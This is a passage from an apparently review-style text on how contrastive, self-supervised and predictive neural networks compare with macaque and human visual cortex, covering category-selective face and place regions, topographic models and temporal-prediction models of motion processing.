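Researchers had good reason to look for such a network. xcorr's *Unsupervised models of the brain* (2021), a review of that year's research, calculates that to give a child a million labels, a parent would have to name a new object every 5 seconds, for 3 hours a day, for more than a year. Monkeys also have an IT cortex, although nobody teaches them the names of objects.

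Contrastive learning turned out to be the most successful substitute. It starts with a photograph from which a program makes two altered views, for example by cropping different parts of it, flipping one of them and shifting the colours. The network turns each view into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, scaled so that as a vector it has length 1. The similarity $s$ of two embeddings is their dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The network also has embeddings of other photographs, called negatives. Its task is to pick out the partner of the first view from a line-up of that partner and the negatives. The loss is

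$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity between the two matching views, $s_k$ is the similarity between the first view and negative $k$, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct match.

Suppose the matching view has a similarity of 0.9, two negatives have similarities of 0.1 and 0.0, and the temperature is 0.5. The three exponentials are $e^{1.8} = 6.05$, $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ and $e^0 = 1$. The probability of the correct match is 6.05 / 8.27, or about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. With a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give a probability above 0.999 and a loss close to zero. At a low temperature, a small lead over the negatives is therefore enough to make the loss small.

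Training raises the similarity of the matching pair and lowers that of the negatives, some more strongly than others. The slope of the loss with respect to a negative's similarity is $p_k/\tau$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the network wrongly assigns to that negative. In the example these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.12, so training more strongly lowers the similarity of the negative that looks more like the original. Over many photographs, the network has to learn features that distinguish an image from the others most like it and that remain after the image is altered.

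The negatives also prevent a trivial solution. If training only pulled matching views together, the network could give every image the same embedding. In this example, which includes negatives, that would make all three similarities 1, the probability 1/3 and the loss 1.10, which is much worse than 0.31. Some later methods, such as BYOL, avoid this collapse without negatives.

The loss contains no information about categories, so it pushes photographs of two different cats apart like any other pair. Their representations still tend to end up near each other, because cats share many of the features that distinguish a photograph of a cat from most other photographs.

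The choice of alterations determines what the network learns to ignore. Shifting the colours trains it to disregard colour, though colour helps to tell ripe fruit from unripe, and cropping trains it to disregard position and size. Yerxa (2025), in *Contrastive-Equivariant self-supervised learning improves alignment with primate visual area IT*, changed the objective so that the representation keeps some information about how each view was altered, and found that it predicted IT better. Training a network to ignore the alterations completely is therefore probably the wrong way to model IT.

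### Eleven objectives and macaque neurons

Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021) used recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT to compare many training objectives in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*. In the 2025 lecture *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, Yamins, the study's senior author, lists eleven objectives that used no category labels, along with supervised training and an untrained network.

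Two of the eleven were in the tradition of reconstruction and prediction: an autoencoder, which rebuilds its input from a compressed code, and PredNet, which predicts the next frame of a video. A third, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), combines prediction with a contrastive loss. Three more were each trained on a task about a single image, either working out the relative position of two patches, restoring the colours of a greyscale picture (colourisation), or estimating the distance of each point. Estimating distance requires a target from outside the picture, which another sense might supply in an animal. The other five, including SimCLR, compared the embeddings of many images.

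The most important of those five was Local Aggregation, which Zhuang, Zhai and Yamins (2019), in *Local Aggregation for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Embeddings*, had introduced two years earlier. It addresses the problem of the two cats. Ordinary contrastive learning spreads all images apart, including those that belong together. Local Aggregation looks at where each image currently lies in the embedding space and finds a set $B$ of background neighbours and a set $C$ of especially close ones. Training then lowers

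$$L = -\log\frac{P(C\cap B)}{P(B)}$$

where $P$ of a set is the probability of choosing one of its members in a line-up like the one above. The loss falls when an image moves towards its close neighbours and away from the rest of the background. The network chooses the neighbours afresh as training goes on, so clusters can form without anyone naming them.

To compare a layer with a neuron, Zhuang and colleagues used a form of linear predictivity that needs relatively few weights. Ramjee (2021), in slides that share the paper's title, describes it as one map over positions, $m_s$, and one over feature channels, $m_c$. The predicted response is

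$$\hat r = \sum_{x,y}\sum_{k} m_s(x,y)\,m_c(k)\,a(x,y,k)$$

where $a(x,y,k)$ is the activity of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$. A layer with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels would need 25,088 weights in an ordinary regression, but needs only 49 + 512 = 561 here. The saving comes from assuming that a neuron responds to the same mixture of features everywhere in its receptive field. The researchers reported the median noise-corrected correlation over neurons, from the best layer.

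The best contrastive methods predicted neural responses in several areas of the ventral stream at least as well as supervised training did. Early layers fitted V1 best, middle layers V4 and late layers IT. In an earlier version of the work, *Self-supervised Neural Network Models of Higher Visual Cortex Development*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2019) found that Local Aggregation predicted responses in both V4 and IT slightly better than supervised training did.

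The other objectives failed at different stages. The autoencoder predicted only V1 well. The single-image puzzles, including colourisation, predicted V4 accurately but not IT. PredNet did worse than the contrastive methods, but its result is harder to interpret because PredNet is a particular recurrent architecture as well as an objective. CPC predicted V1 well but V4 and IT only moderately well, even though its loss is also contrastive. A contrastive loss is therefore not enough by itself, and what the network has to match also matters.

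The pattern fits what each task requires. To rebuild an image, an autoencoder must keep whatever takes up many pixels, but an object's identity may depend on only a few. A network can often restore colour from local texture, such as green for grass, without recognising anything. To tell a cropped and recoloured photograph from thousands of others, a contrastive network needs features of the objects and scenes in it. According to Yamins, contrastive networks were also better at estimating an object's position and size, even though their training favours an embedding that changes little with either. This is probably because layers below the embedding keep information that the embedding discards.

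### A few labels and the pattern of errors

Supervised networks still matched human behaviour better than unsupervised ones. In the behavioural test, people saw an image from one of 24 categories for 100 milliseconds, then chose between the right category and a wrong one. Each network made the same choices through a simple classifier trained on its second-to-last layer. The researchers compared errors image by image, so a network could score highly only if it tended to make errors on the same images as people did.

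In the 2019 version, Local Aggregation had matched supervised training in V4 and IT, but its errors were less human-like. Zhuang and colleagues then gave the network labels for 3% of ImageNet, about 36,000 images. At xcorr's rate of one label every 5 seconds, a child could receive that many in 50 hours. A method called Local Label Propagation guesses the labels of the remaining images from labelled images nearby in the embedding space, giving more weight to closer ones, and trains the network on those guesses.

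The few labels made the model's errors considerably more human-like, though still less so than fully supervised training did. Zhuang and colleagues reported the same improvement in 2021. The behavioural test therefore detected an effect of labelled training that the neural scores did not show. The effect may relate to how people sort objects into named categories, which could depend on areas beyond IT. It may also be present in IT, but the recordings may have contained too few images to show it.

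### Training on what children see

ImageNet is an unrealistic training set for a model of infancy, since it consists of unrelated still photographs that people selected. Zhuang and colleagues also trained networks on SAYCam, video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They used Video Instance Embedding, a method from *Unsupervised Learning from Video with Deep Neural Embeddings* (Zhuang, She and colleagues, 2019) that treats a clip much as Local Aggregation treats a photograph. It gives samples of frames from the same clip a shared embedding, and moves the embeddings of similar clips together and those of other clips apart.

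The resulting network predicted the responses of neurons in the ventral stream far better than PredNet did after training on the same video. It also did somewhat better than Local Aggregation trained on single frames, so frame order helped somewhat. Training on ImageNet still gave slightly better predictions, a statistically significant difference that Ramjee attributes to limits of either the video or the method. These results are the study's best evidence that the match does not depend on carefully selected photographs, although later work with much more child video has complicated that conclusion.

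### The same network with and without labels

*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) reports a closely controlled comparison in people. The networks used AlexNet, the basic design of the labelled network that won in 2014, with a change to how it normalises activity. One set learned without labels. The control set learned to name the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using the same architecture, images, alterations and learning rate.

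The training objective that used no labels was instance-prototype contrastive learning. For each photograph, the program makes five altered views and averages their embeddings into a prototype. Training moves each view's embedding towards this prototype and away from the embeddings of the 4,096 most recent images, which the program keeps in a queue.

A simple test of what the networks had learned labelled each image by a vote among its 200 nearest neighbours in the network's representation. With 1,000 possible categories, the vote was correct for 37% of images in the networks trained without labels, 59% in the control trained with labels and 3.5% in an untrained network. The networks trained without labels had learned a good deal of category structure, though less than the control.

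Konkle and Alvarez compared the models with the brain using two fMRI datasets. In one, seven people saw eight animate and inanimate objects, each at five orientations. In the other, ten people saw 72 everyday inanimate objects. The scoring method combined the two standard measures. Ridge regression first predicted each voxel's response to an image left out of the fit. RSA then compared the dissimilarities among the predicted responses with those among the measured responses. The percentages below are shares of the variance that a model could explain given the noise.

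| Images | Region | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight objects, five orientations | V1 to V3 | 88% | 82% |
| | Posterior object cortex | 84% | 91% |
| | Anterior object cortex | 94% | 87% |
| 72 inanimate objects | V1 to V3 | 74% | 65% |
| | Posterior object cortex | 47% | 41% |
| | Anterior object cortex | 32% | 28% |

After correction for the number of tests, the network trained with labels never scored significantly higher than one trained without them. Untrained networks were competitive in V1 to V3 and to some extent in posterior object cortex, but fell clearly behind in the anterior part. The parity between the two kinds of training is therefore informative about training mainly in the anterior part.

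Konkle and Alvarez also tested newer contrastive networks, including SimCLR, on the inanimate objects. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 26% to 73% across all the networks in that comparison, but the more accurate networks did not match the brain any better. Networks trained on scenes, on a different set of object photographs, or on a mixture of objects, faces and places scored about as well as those trained on ImageNet. The main exception was a network trained only on faces, which matched object cortex less well on the orientation images, but it matched anterior object cortex as well as the others did on the 72 inanimate objects.

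### Differences in method

The two studies of unlabelled training share few methods. Zhuang and colleagues predicted responses at individual recording sites in macaques, mostly with the ResNet-18 network design, and took the median score. Konkle and Alvarez used human fMRI and AlexNet, and scored the pattern of dissimilarities across a whole region. The studies also used different images and different contrastive objectives. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the parity is an accident of one dataset.

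However, both studies fitted weights from the network to the brain, and the main comparison in 2014 did not. Part of the apparent reversal could therefore come from a more lenient scoring method. Konkle and Alvarez checked this by repeating their analysis with classic RSA, without the regression step. All the correlations fell, but the networks trained without labels still matched the brain at least as well as those trained with labels, except in anterior object cortex for the objects at different orientations, where the network trained with labels did better.

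Konkle and Alvarez suggest that the labelled network's advantage on the orientation images comes from the choice of alterations. Their program never rotated an image, so the unlabelled networks were not trained to treat an upright dog and an inverted dog as alike. Labels could provide this training, since photographs of one category show objects at various angles. But the orientation images were also the only ones to include both animate and inanimate things, so the advantage could instead reflect the category grouping that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had found missing from unsupervised models. Training with rotated views would help to decide between these explanations.

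The regression step also has a drawback, which is that it let untrained networks score well. Their predicted dissimilarities were all close to zero, but the small differences among them resembled the brain's, and fitting amplified those differences. Konkle and Alvarez suggest that this much reweighting may be too flexible.

### What equal scores establish

These studies provide several counterexamples to the claim that labels are necessary. Networks trained without labels can match macaque neurons and human fMRI responses as well as networks trained with labels do. The 2014 conclusion held for the unsupervised models of its time but not for unsupervised learning in general.

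It is much harder to argue from these results that the brain uses a contrastive objective. If two hypotheses predict the same score, observing that score does not change the odds between them. People who prefer the unlabelled objective do so mainly because infants and monkeys do not receive a million labels, which is a strong argument but does not depend on comparisons between networks and brains.

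The scores count against autoencoders and colourisation as accounts of IT, at least with the networks and images that Zhuang and colleagues used, but they do little to separate the highest-scoring objectives. Architectures are also hard to separate by score. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), from Kriegeskorte's laboratory, found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* that quite different networks could reach good scores.

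Parity also does not refute the idea that categories shape the visual system. These theories usually concern a few broad divisions, such as animate and inanimate, or faces, bodies and scenes. The labelled networks learned much finer distinctions, as Konkle and Alvarez point out, including 90 breeds of dog and three kinds of crab, so they test such theories poorly. Mehta and Bonner's later work with very coarse labels comes closer to testing them.

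To explain how a brain could carry out contrastive learning, Konkle and Alvarez propose that eye movements could supply the different views of one scene and that the hippocampus, which stores recent experience, could supply the negatives. These suggestions are reasonable, but the fMRI data do not test them. The researchers present their networks as proof that certain representations can be learned from images, not as direct models of the brain.

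For the 72 inanimate objects, both kinds of training left around 70% of the explainable variance in anterior object cortex unexplained. Earlier work on the same brain data found that responses there followed people's judgements of shape more closely than their judgements of meaning, whereas convolutional networks rely heavily on local texture. If this reliance on texture caused the shortfall, the architecture limited both scores and could have hidden a real difference between the training objectives.

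## Face and place regions in networks trained without labels

The human comparisons so far pooled large stretches of object cortex, which contains small regions that respond far more strongly to one category than to any other. The fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds most to faces. The nearby parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds most to scenes such as rooms and streets. Other regions respond most to bodies or written words. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* notes that the FFA lies in nearly the same place in every adult. This regularity is one reason to suspect that evolution built the region in.

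Researchers disagree about whether face and place regions need category-specific mechanisms. On one view, the FFA exists for recognising people and the PPA for finding one's way, and their connections to other parts of the brain shape their tuning from the start. Face-selective cortex connects to the amygdala and other areas involved in social life, and scene-selective cortex connects to the hippocampus, which supports navigation. Brain damage can also impair recognition of one category and spare others. The opposing view is that one general learning process produces all these regions because faces and places look so different from other things. Its supporters point out that most categories have no region of their own, and that activity outside the FFA also carries information about faces.

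### Selective units and what silencing them does

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, looked for such specialisation in a network that had never received a label. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet with Barlow Twins, an objective that applies Barlow's idea of reducing redundancy to a deep network. Two altered views of every image in a batch pass through the network. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across the batch, between output $i$ for one set of views and output $j$ for the other. Training lowers

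$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term makes each output respond similarly to both views of an image, and the second stops different outputs from carrying the same information. The method uses no negative examples, but Prince and colleagues count it as contrastive because its representations distinguish individual images.

To find the fusiform face area (FFA) in a person, researchers show pictures of several categories and mark the voxels that respond most to faces. Prince and colleagues applied this procedure, called a functional localiser, to the network's units. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. In one late layer of the trained network, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained network, 14.6% were, but their selectivity was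 weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures. The second set was an important check because *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* had reported face-selective units without any training.

The researchers then silenced one group of selective units at a time by setting their activity to zero. They measured the effect with a simple classifier that sorted images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its answer counted as correct if the right category was among its five best guesses. Without the face units, accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by 53 percentage points on average. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on those ten categories by about 2 points. Silencing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern.

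Selective deficits after brain damage are among the strongest evidence for separate face and place modules. This network developed separable groups of units without any designed modules, so a selective deficit does not show that the damaged part was built in. The analogy with patients is loose, however, because the experiment could not test their deficit, which is in recognising people. ImageNet has no category for human faces, and the categories most impaired by the loss of face units were mainly dog breeds, along with objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts.

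### Predicting the regions, and a network trained only on faces

Prince and colleagues also used the selective units to predict fMRI responses in eight people. They predicted each brain region only from units selective for the same category, such as face units for face regions. The weights could not be negative, and a penalty kept most of them at zero. On 515 natural images left out of the fit, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.58 for one part of the FFA, 0.69 for the PPA, 0.48 for a body region and 0.28 for a word region.

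A second AlexNet, trained to tell 3,372 people apart by their faces, reached only 0.32 in the same part of the FFA. This counts against the idea that the FFA's responses come from learning about faces alone. But the test images were varied natural scenes, and a network trained only on faces had no chance to learn how a dog or a clock differs from a face. Prince and colleagues did not test whether the general network also predicts how the FFA's responses differ from face to face. Other researchers have found that networks trained only to classify objects are poor at identifying individual people.

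The two networks also differed in objective, since the face network learned from labels, so the comparison is mainly about the images they were trained on. An AlexNet trained with ImageNet labels developed selective units too, and its units predicted responses in the brain regions about as well as the unlabelled network's did. Labelled and unlabelled networks also perform about equally well in broader comparisons with object cortex.

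In *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain with DNN Models*, Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) found that contrastive networks trained on photographs chosen to represent everyday life developed separate response components for faces, places and food. Training on greyscale photographs largely removed the food component. Training on objects cut out from their backgrounds prevented all three components from developing robustly, although the network could still sort images into categories about as well.

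### A stricter set of known signatures

Units with quite different tuning can all respond more to faces than to other categories. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, therefore tested the finer preferences that decades of brain imaging have found in the fusiform face area and parahippocampal place area. They used the same localiser on 32 people and on eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different self-supervised objectives. They then showed both groups 5,152 images of 40 kinds and compared the average responses.

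Across the 40 conditions, the networks' scene units had an average correlation of 0.93 with the PPA, and their face units had an average correlation of 0.73 with the FFA. The scene correlation fell to 0.83 when scenes were left out, and the face correlation fell to 0.59 when faces were left out. The units therefore also shared some of the regions' graded preferences among conditions outside their preferred category. The brain measurements had reliabilities above 0.98 at this level of averaging, so noise cannot explain the lower correlation for faces.

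| Comparison | People | The eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Curved or straight-edged textures and objects | FFA: curved; PPA: straight-edged | Same in all eight |
| Animals or large objects | FFA: animals; PPA: large objects | Same, consistently |
| Animal faces, or objects that seem to have a face, against ordinary objects | FFA: faces | Same, consistently |
| Cartoon faces or objects | FFA: cartoon faces | Same in one, opposite in four |
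| Eyes alone or objects | FFA: eyes | Same in four, opposite in three |
| Empty room or its surfaces rearranged | PPA: empty room | Same, consistently |
| Empty room or four pieces of furniture | PPA: empty room | Same in three, opposite in four |

The networks left out of a row's count showed no significant difference. In both brains and networks, the preferences for animals and large objects persisted even when the pictures were too scrambled for people to recognise.

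The networks also coped less well than the FFA and PPA with changes in size. When the pictures shrank to a ninth of their area, category still affected both brain regions more than size did, but it had the larger effect on face units in only four networks and on scene units in only two. Training had included heavy cropping, so a lack of variation in scale is an unlikely cause. The furniture result may come from the training pictures, since only about 0.2% of a sample from ImageNet showed an empty room. The failure with cartoon faces, which are line drawings, suggests that the units had learned only part of what makes a shape face-like.

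Janini and Cichy emphasise the effects that the networks reproduced. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* concludes, more negatively, that the selectivity of network units differs in form from that of the FFA, the PPA and a body region. The two conclusions are compatible if the networks capture the broad preferences of these regions but not the more specific ones.

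### Adding a cortical sheet

In an ordinary network, face units have no position relative to one another, whereas in the cortex they cluster in patches. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*, gave each unit of a ResNet-18 a fixed place on a simulated sheet of cortex, one sheet per layer. They then trained the network on ImageNet with the contrastive objective SimCLR plus a spatial penalty in each layer:

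$$L = L_{\text{SimCLR}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} \big[1 - \text{corr}(r, D)\big], \qquad D = \frac{1}{d+1}$$

For each pair of neighbouring units, $r$ is the correlation between their responses and $d$ is the distance between them. The penalty is low when pairs that are closer together respond more alike. It depends on relative closeness, so it works on sheets of different sizes.

With $\alpha$ at 0.25, the network developed maps like those at both ends of the ventral stream. In an early layer, the preferred edge orientation changed gradually across the sheet, as in macaque V1. In places all orientations met around a point, a pattern known as a pinwheel, though there were somewhat fewer pinwheels than in the macaque. The same layer had smooth maps of preference for colour and for fine or coarse detail. In a late layer, units selective for faces, bodies, places and written characters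 formed patches similar in number and size to those in people, and face units overlapped more with body units than with place units. The late layer also had object patches, which the human data lacked, and a large central place patch between face patches, an arrangement not found in people.

Some of this match comes from how Margalit and colleagues set up the model. They rearranged the units of an already trained network so that neighbours responded alike to striped patterns, then reset all the weights and trained it again. They also chose $\alpha$ by comparing the maps with brain data. But a single value of $\alpha$ gave good results on most of the measures, and without the penalty the maps were much less smooth and had no clear patches.

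Replacing SimCLR with training on labels hardly changed the V1 maps, but it removed the category patches. The unlabelled objective had a clear advantage here, unlike in the earlier comparisons of object cortex. However, the same $\alpha$ may not balance the penalty against a different main objective in the same way, and labelled training might need a stronger penalty.

Face and scene regions can also form without a spatial penalty during training. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, obtained them by laying out the features of a trained network smoothly on a sheet. However, topographic networks do not reproduce every map in the brain. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, found a gradient in the brain that follows how much things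 are involved in action, with hands and tools close together. Cortinovis's doctoral thesis reports that topographic networks consistently fail to capture this gradient.

### Single units and single face cells

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) made a finer comparison, between individual network units and individual neurons, in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective patch of macaque IT, taken while two monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces.

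Their model, a beta-variational autoencoder (β-VAE), compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. For each of these latent units, an encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and a decoder works from a random sample of that distribution. Training raises

$$\text{reconstruction quality} - \beta \sum_k \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_k^2\right)$$

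The second part is a penalty for using the code. A unit that ignores the image, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, has a penalty of zero. A unit with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has a penalty of 2.32, so using it helps only if it improves the reconstruction by more than $2.32\beta$. A high $\beta$ leaves few units in use, and in practice each tends to represent one way in which the images vary independently. Researchers call this disentangling. In one model, changing a single unit altered the age of the reconstructed face, and changing another altered its smile. The meanings were not always obvious. On average, 32% of 300 people agreed on the best label for a unit, compared with about 12% expected by chance.

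Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron's response from a model's latent units and scored how much each prediction relied on a single unit. With ten units, a neuron predicted by only one unit scores 1, a neuron predicted equally by two units scores 0.70, and a neuron predicted equally by all ten scores 0. The overall score counts neurons with larger regression weights more heavily. The β-VAE scored higher than ordinary autoencoders, PCA, ICA, networks trained to identify faces and a hand-built model of face shape and appearance. It scored about as well as small groups of real neurons used in place of the model. Among 400 versions of the β-VAE, those that disentangled the faces better also matched single neurons better.

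The score does not measure how much of the neurons' activity a model explains, and it is not lowered by neurons that no unit predicts. The β-VAE learned only some of the ways faces vary, and it explained less of the population's activity than most of its rivals. The photographs were also unusually uniform, all cropped frontal views on a grey background. The result is good evidence that some face cells respond along axes much like the model's, but weaker evidence that disentangling is the objective of IT as a whole.

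### Why one-to-one matching is stricter

Zhuang and colleagues found that an autoencoder predicted IT poorly, yet a kind of autoencoder came out ahead in this test. The images and the networks were different, but so was the question that the scoring method asked. Suppose one neuron responds to the strength $f$ of face features and another to the strength $s$ of scene features, and the two vary independently by the same amount. A model has two units, $u_1 = f + s$ and $u_2 = f - s$. A fitted linear map recovers both neurons perfectly:

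$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_2), \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 - u_2)$$

Yet neither unit closely matches either neuron, and the best correlation between a unit and a neuron is only 0.71. The regression fits equally well after any invertible mixing of a model's units, because it can undo the mixing. One-to-one matching allows no mixing. The positive weights that Prince and colleagues required allow some mixing. In this example, they allow the formula for $f$ but not the one for $s$.

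These differences affect results on real data. When Prince and colleagues used ordinary regression, even scene units predicted face regions fairly well, and the correspondence between units and regions of the same type disappeared. Margalit and colleagues found that networks with and without the spatial penalty scored about equally under linear maps, whatever their main objective. When they instead assigned each voxel to a single unit, the networks' scores differed clearly, and the contrastive network with $\alpha$ at 0.25 did best. Researchers have since tested topographic networks with mappings based on how well one animal's responses transform into another's, which sets a more principled limit on mixing.

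Requiring single network units to match voxels can be too strict a test. A voxel averages over many neurons, so we should not expect any one unit to match it exactly. Two brains with the same code could also divide that code differently among their cells.

### The reply from innateness

These findings are compatible with built-in face machinery. They show that general learning could produce regions like the FFA and PPA, but not that it does so in people. Zheng and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of what is possible in principle. Janini and Cichy note that they did not test networks with category-specific objectives, which might match the regions as well or better.

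Some of the evidence for innateness comes from people who have never seen a face. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) taught congenitally blind adults to recognise faces from sounds that encode images. Parts of the fusiform gyrus then responded more to those faces than to other trained categories. A network that learns only from images does not explain this. Because the adults had received training, though, the finding suggests that the region has suitable connections from birth rather than a built-in template of a face.

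Experiments on monkeys point to a role for both inborn biases and experience. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that still looked preferentially at faces after several months without seeing any. But *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that macaques raised for a year by masked carers had no face regions in IT, while regions for hands, bodies and scenes developed in their usual places. Later exposure to faces never fully made up the difference. A crude inborn tendency to look at faces could reconcile the two results, by giving infants the experience of faces from which a general learning process then builds the region. Infant brain imaging does not rule this out, since Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, studied babies of 2.6 months and older, who had already seen many faces.

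Depriving a network of faces has a different effect than it had on the monkeys. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from AlexNet's training set. Face-selective units still developed, though they were less specific to faces. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization* reports a similar result for networks fitted directly to brain responses. Either the units respond to shapes that faces share with other things, or the usual criterion for selectivity is too lenient to detect the deficit seen in the monkeys. In both cases, a face-selective unit in a network is a poor guide to how much a brain's face region depends on seeing faces.

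These models also don't explain where the regions are in the brain. Even the topographic network models each area as a separate square sheet, without the folds or long-range connections of a real cortex, so it cannot predict that a face region will form in the fusiform gyrus.

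## Predicting the next moment or the next glance

The networks that developed face and scene units learned from still photographs. An animal sees a continuous stream of images, so each new image can serve as the training target for a prediction made just before it. Many researchers therefore suspect that the brain learns by predicting. However, they use "prediction" for at least three ideas, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others.

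### Predictive coding, temporal prediction and slowness

Predictive coding is a theory about circuits. *Shaping the Cortical Landscape*, a review of feedback connections, traces it to Mumford. In the version that Rao and Ballard published in 1999, each visual area sends the area below it a prediction of that area's activity. The lower area subtracts the prediction from its input and sends only the remainder, the prediction error, back up. Rao and Ballard trained their model on still images, and it predicted the current image, so the prediction need not concern the future. The model accounts for V1 neurons that respond less to a long line than to a short one. Contours in nature usually continue, so a long line matches the higher area's prediction and leaves little error.

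Temporal prediction is a training objective in which a network learns to predict what comes next from the recent past. It does not require any neuron to signal an error. It favours a code that keeps only the features useful for predicting the future, whereas sparse coding and predictive coding are both meant to represent the whole of the current input.

Slowness is also a training objective, under which a representation should change little from one moment to the next. VisNet's trace rule is an example, and so is the proposal from DiCarlo and colleagues that IT learns from closeness in time. Slow feature analysis, a standard version, lowers

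$$\big\langle (h_{t+1} - h_t)^2 \big\rangle$$

for each output $h$, while holding the output's variance fixed and keeping different outputs uncorrelated. Without those conditions, an output that never changed would be a perfect solution.

When a ball rolls across a room, its identity stays the same, so both the slowness and prediction objectives can favour a unit that represents it. The ball's position keeps changing, so the slowness objective penalises a unit that represents position, but a network needs that information to predict the next frame.

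Some models combine these ideas. PredNet predicts the next frame of a video, as in temporal prediction, and sends its errors up to the next layer, as in predictive coding. Its poor score in the macaque comparison by Zhuang and colleagues could therefore be evidence against either idea, or against neither.

### Temporal prediction and the motion pathway

The clearest tests of temporal prediction come from a group in Oxford. In *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018) trained simple networks to predict the next few moments of natural video or sound. The units developed receptive fields like those in primary visual and auditory cortex, and the networks that predicted better had more realistic receptive fields.

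Many objectives produce edge filters, so a filter's spatial shape is weak evidence for any one of them. Its timing is more informative. When trained on video, sparse coding and ICA tend to produce filters whose strength rises and falls symmetrically over time, whereas real neurons and units trained on temporal prediction weight the most recent moments more heavily.

Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, then stacked four such networks. Each one lowers

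$$\sum_t \big\| \hat u(t+1) - u(t+1) \big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_w |w|$$

where $\hat u(t+1)$ is a prediction from the previous five time steps, and the second term keeps most weights near zero. For the lowest network, $u$ is the video itself, and the prediction reaches 40 milliseconds ahead. For each of the others, $u$ is the activity of the network below. The researchers trained the networks one at a time from the bottom up, on about 17 minutes of greyscale wildlife footage.

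The lowest network developed round receptive fields with a centre and an opposing surround, like those of retinal cells. With a weaker penalty on the weights, it developed edge detectors instead. Singer and colleagues suggest that a similar trade-off between prediction and wiring could explain why mice and rabbits have more orientation-tuned retinal cells than macaques do. The second network developed units like V1 simple cells. Most tuned units in the third and fourth networks resembled complex cells, which respond to an edge anywhere in their receptive field.

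A few units in the top network also responded to the overall direction of a moving pattern rather than the direction of one of its parts. A neuron with a small receptive field cannot signal which way a whole object is moving, because a moving edge seen through a small window reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself. Researchers test for responses to overall motion with plaids, made of two gratings that drift in different directions. Most V1 neurons respond to the direction of one of the gratings, but some neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the direction of the whole plaid. MT belongs to the dorsal stream, the pathway from V1 that processes motion and helps to guide action. Only 3 of the 37 direction-selective units in the top network responded to the plaid's overall direction, compared with about 23% of neurons in MT. Adding sideways camera movement to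 the training footage raised the number across the whole model to 19, so the original footage accounted for part of the shortfall.

To isolate the effect of the objective, Singer and colleagues trained the same stack to reproduce the current frame instead of predicting the next one. The number of simple-cell-like units fell to about 2% of what it had been, and the complex-cell-like units disappeared. This is a rather weak control, because the current frame was among the inputs and the network could copy it. Shuffling the frames, which leaves nothing regular to predict, also removed most of the cell-like units.

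The researchers also measured how well several models predicted the responses of macaque V1. VGG is a deep network trained on labelled photographs, and the wavelet model is a fixed set of edge filters based on classical descriptions of V1. The sparse autoencoder and the slowness model had the same architecture as the temporal prediction model.

| Model | Still images, compared with temporal prediction | Films, compared with temporal prediction |
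|---|---|---|
| VGG | Slightly better | No significant difference |
| Wavelet model | Slightly worse | Worse |
| PredNet | Slightly better | Worse |
| Sparse autoencoder | Slightly worse | Worse |
| Slowness | Slightly better | Worse |

The dataset for still images had responses from 166 neurons, but the one for films had only 23 recordings, so a real difference from VGG on the films could easily have gone undetected. The film results nevertheless favour temporal prediction over slowness and over reconstructing the present. They are weaker evidence against PredNet, which has a different architecture.

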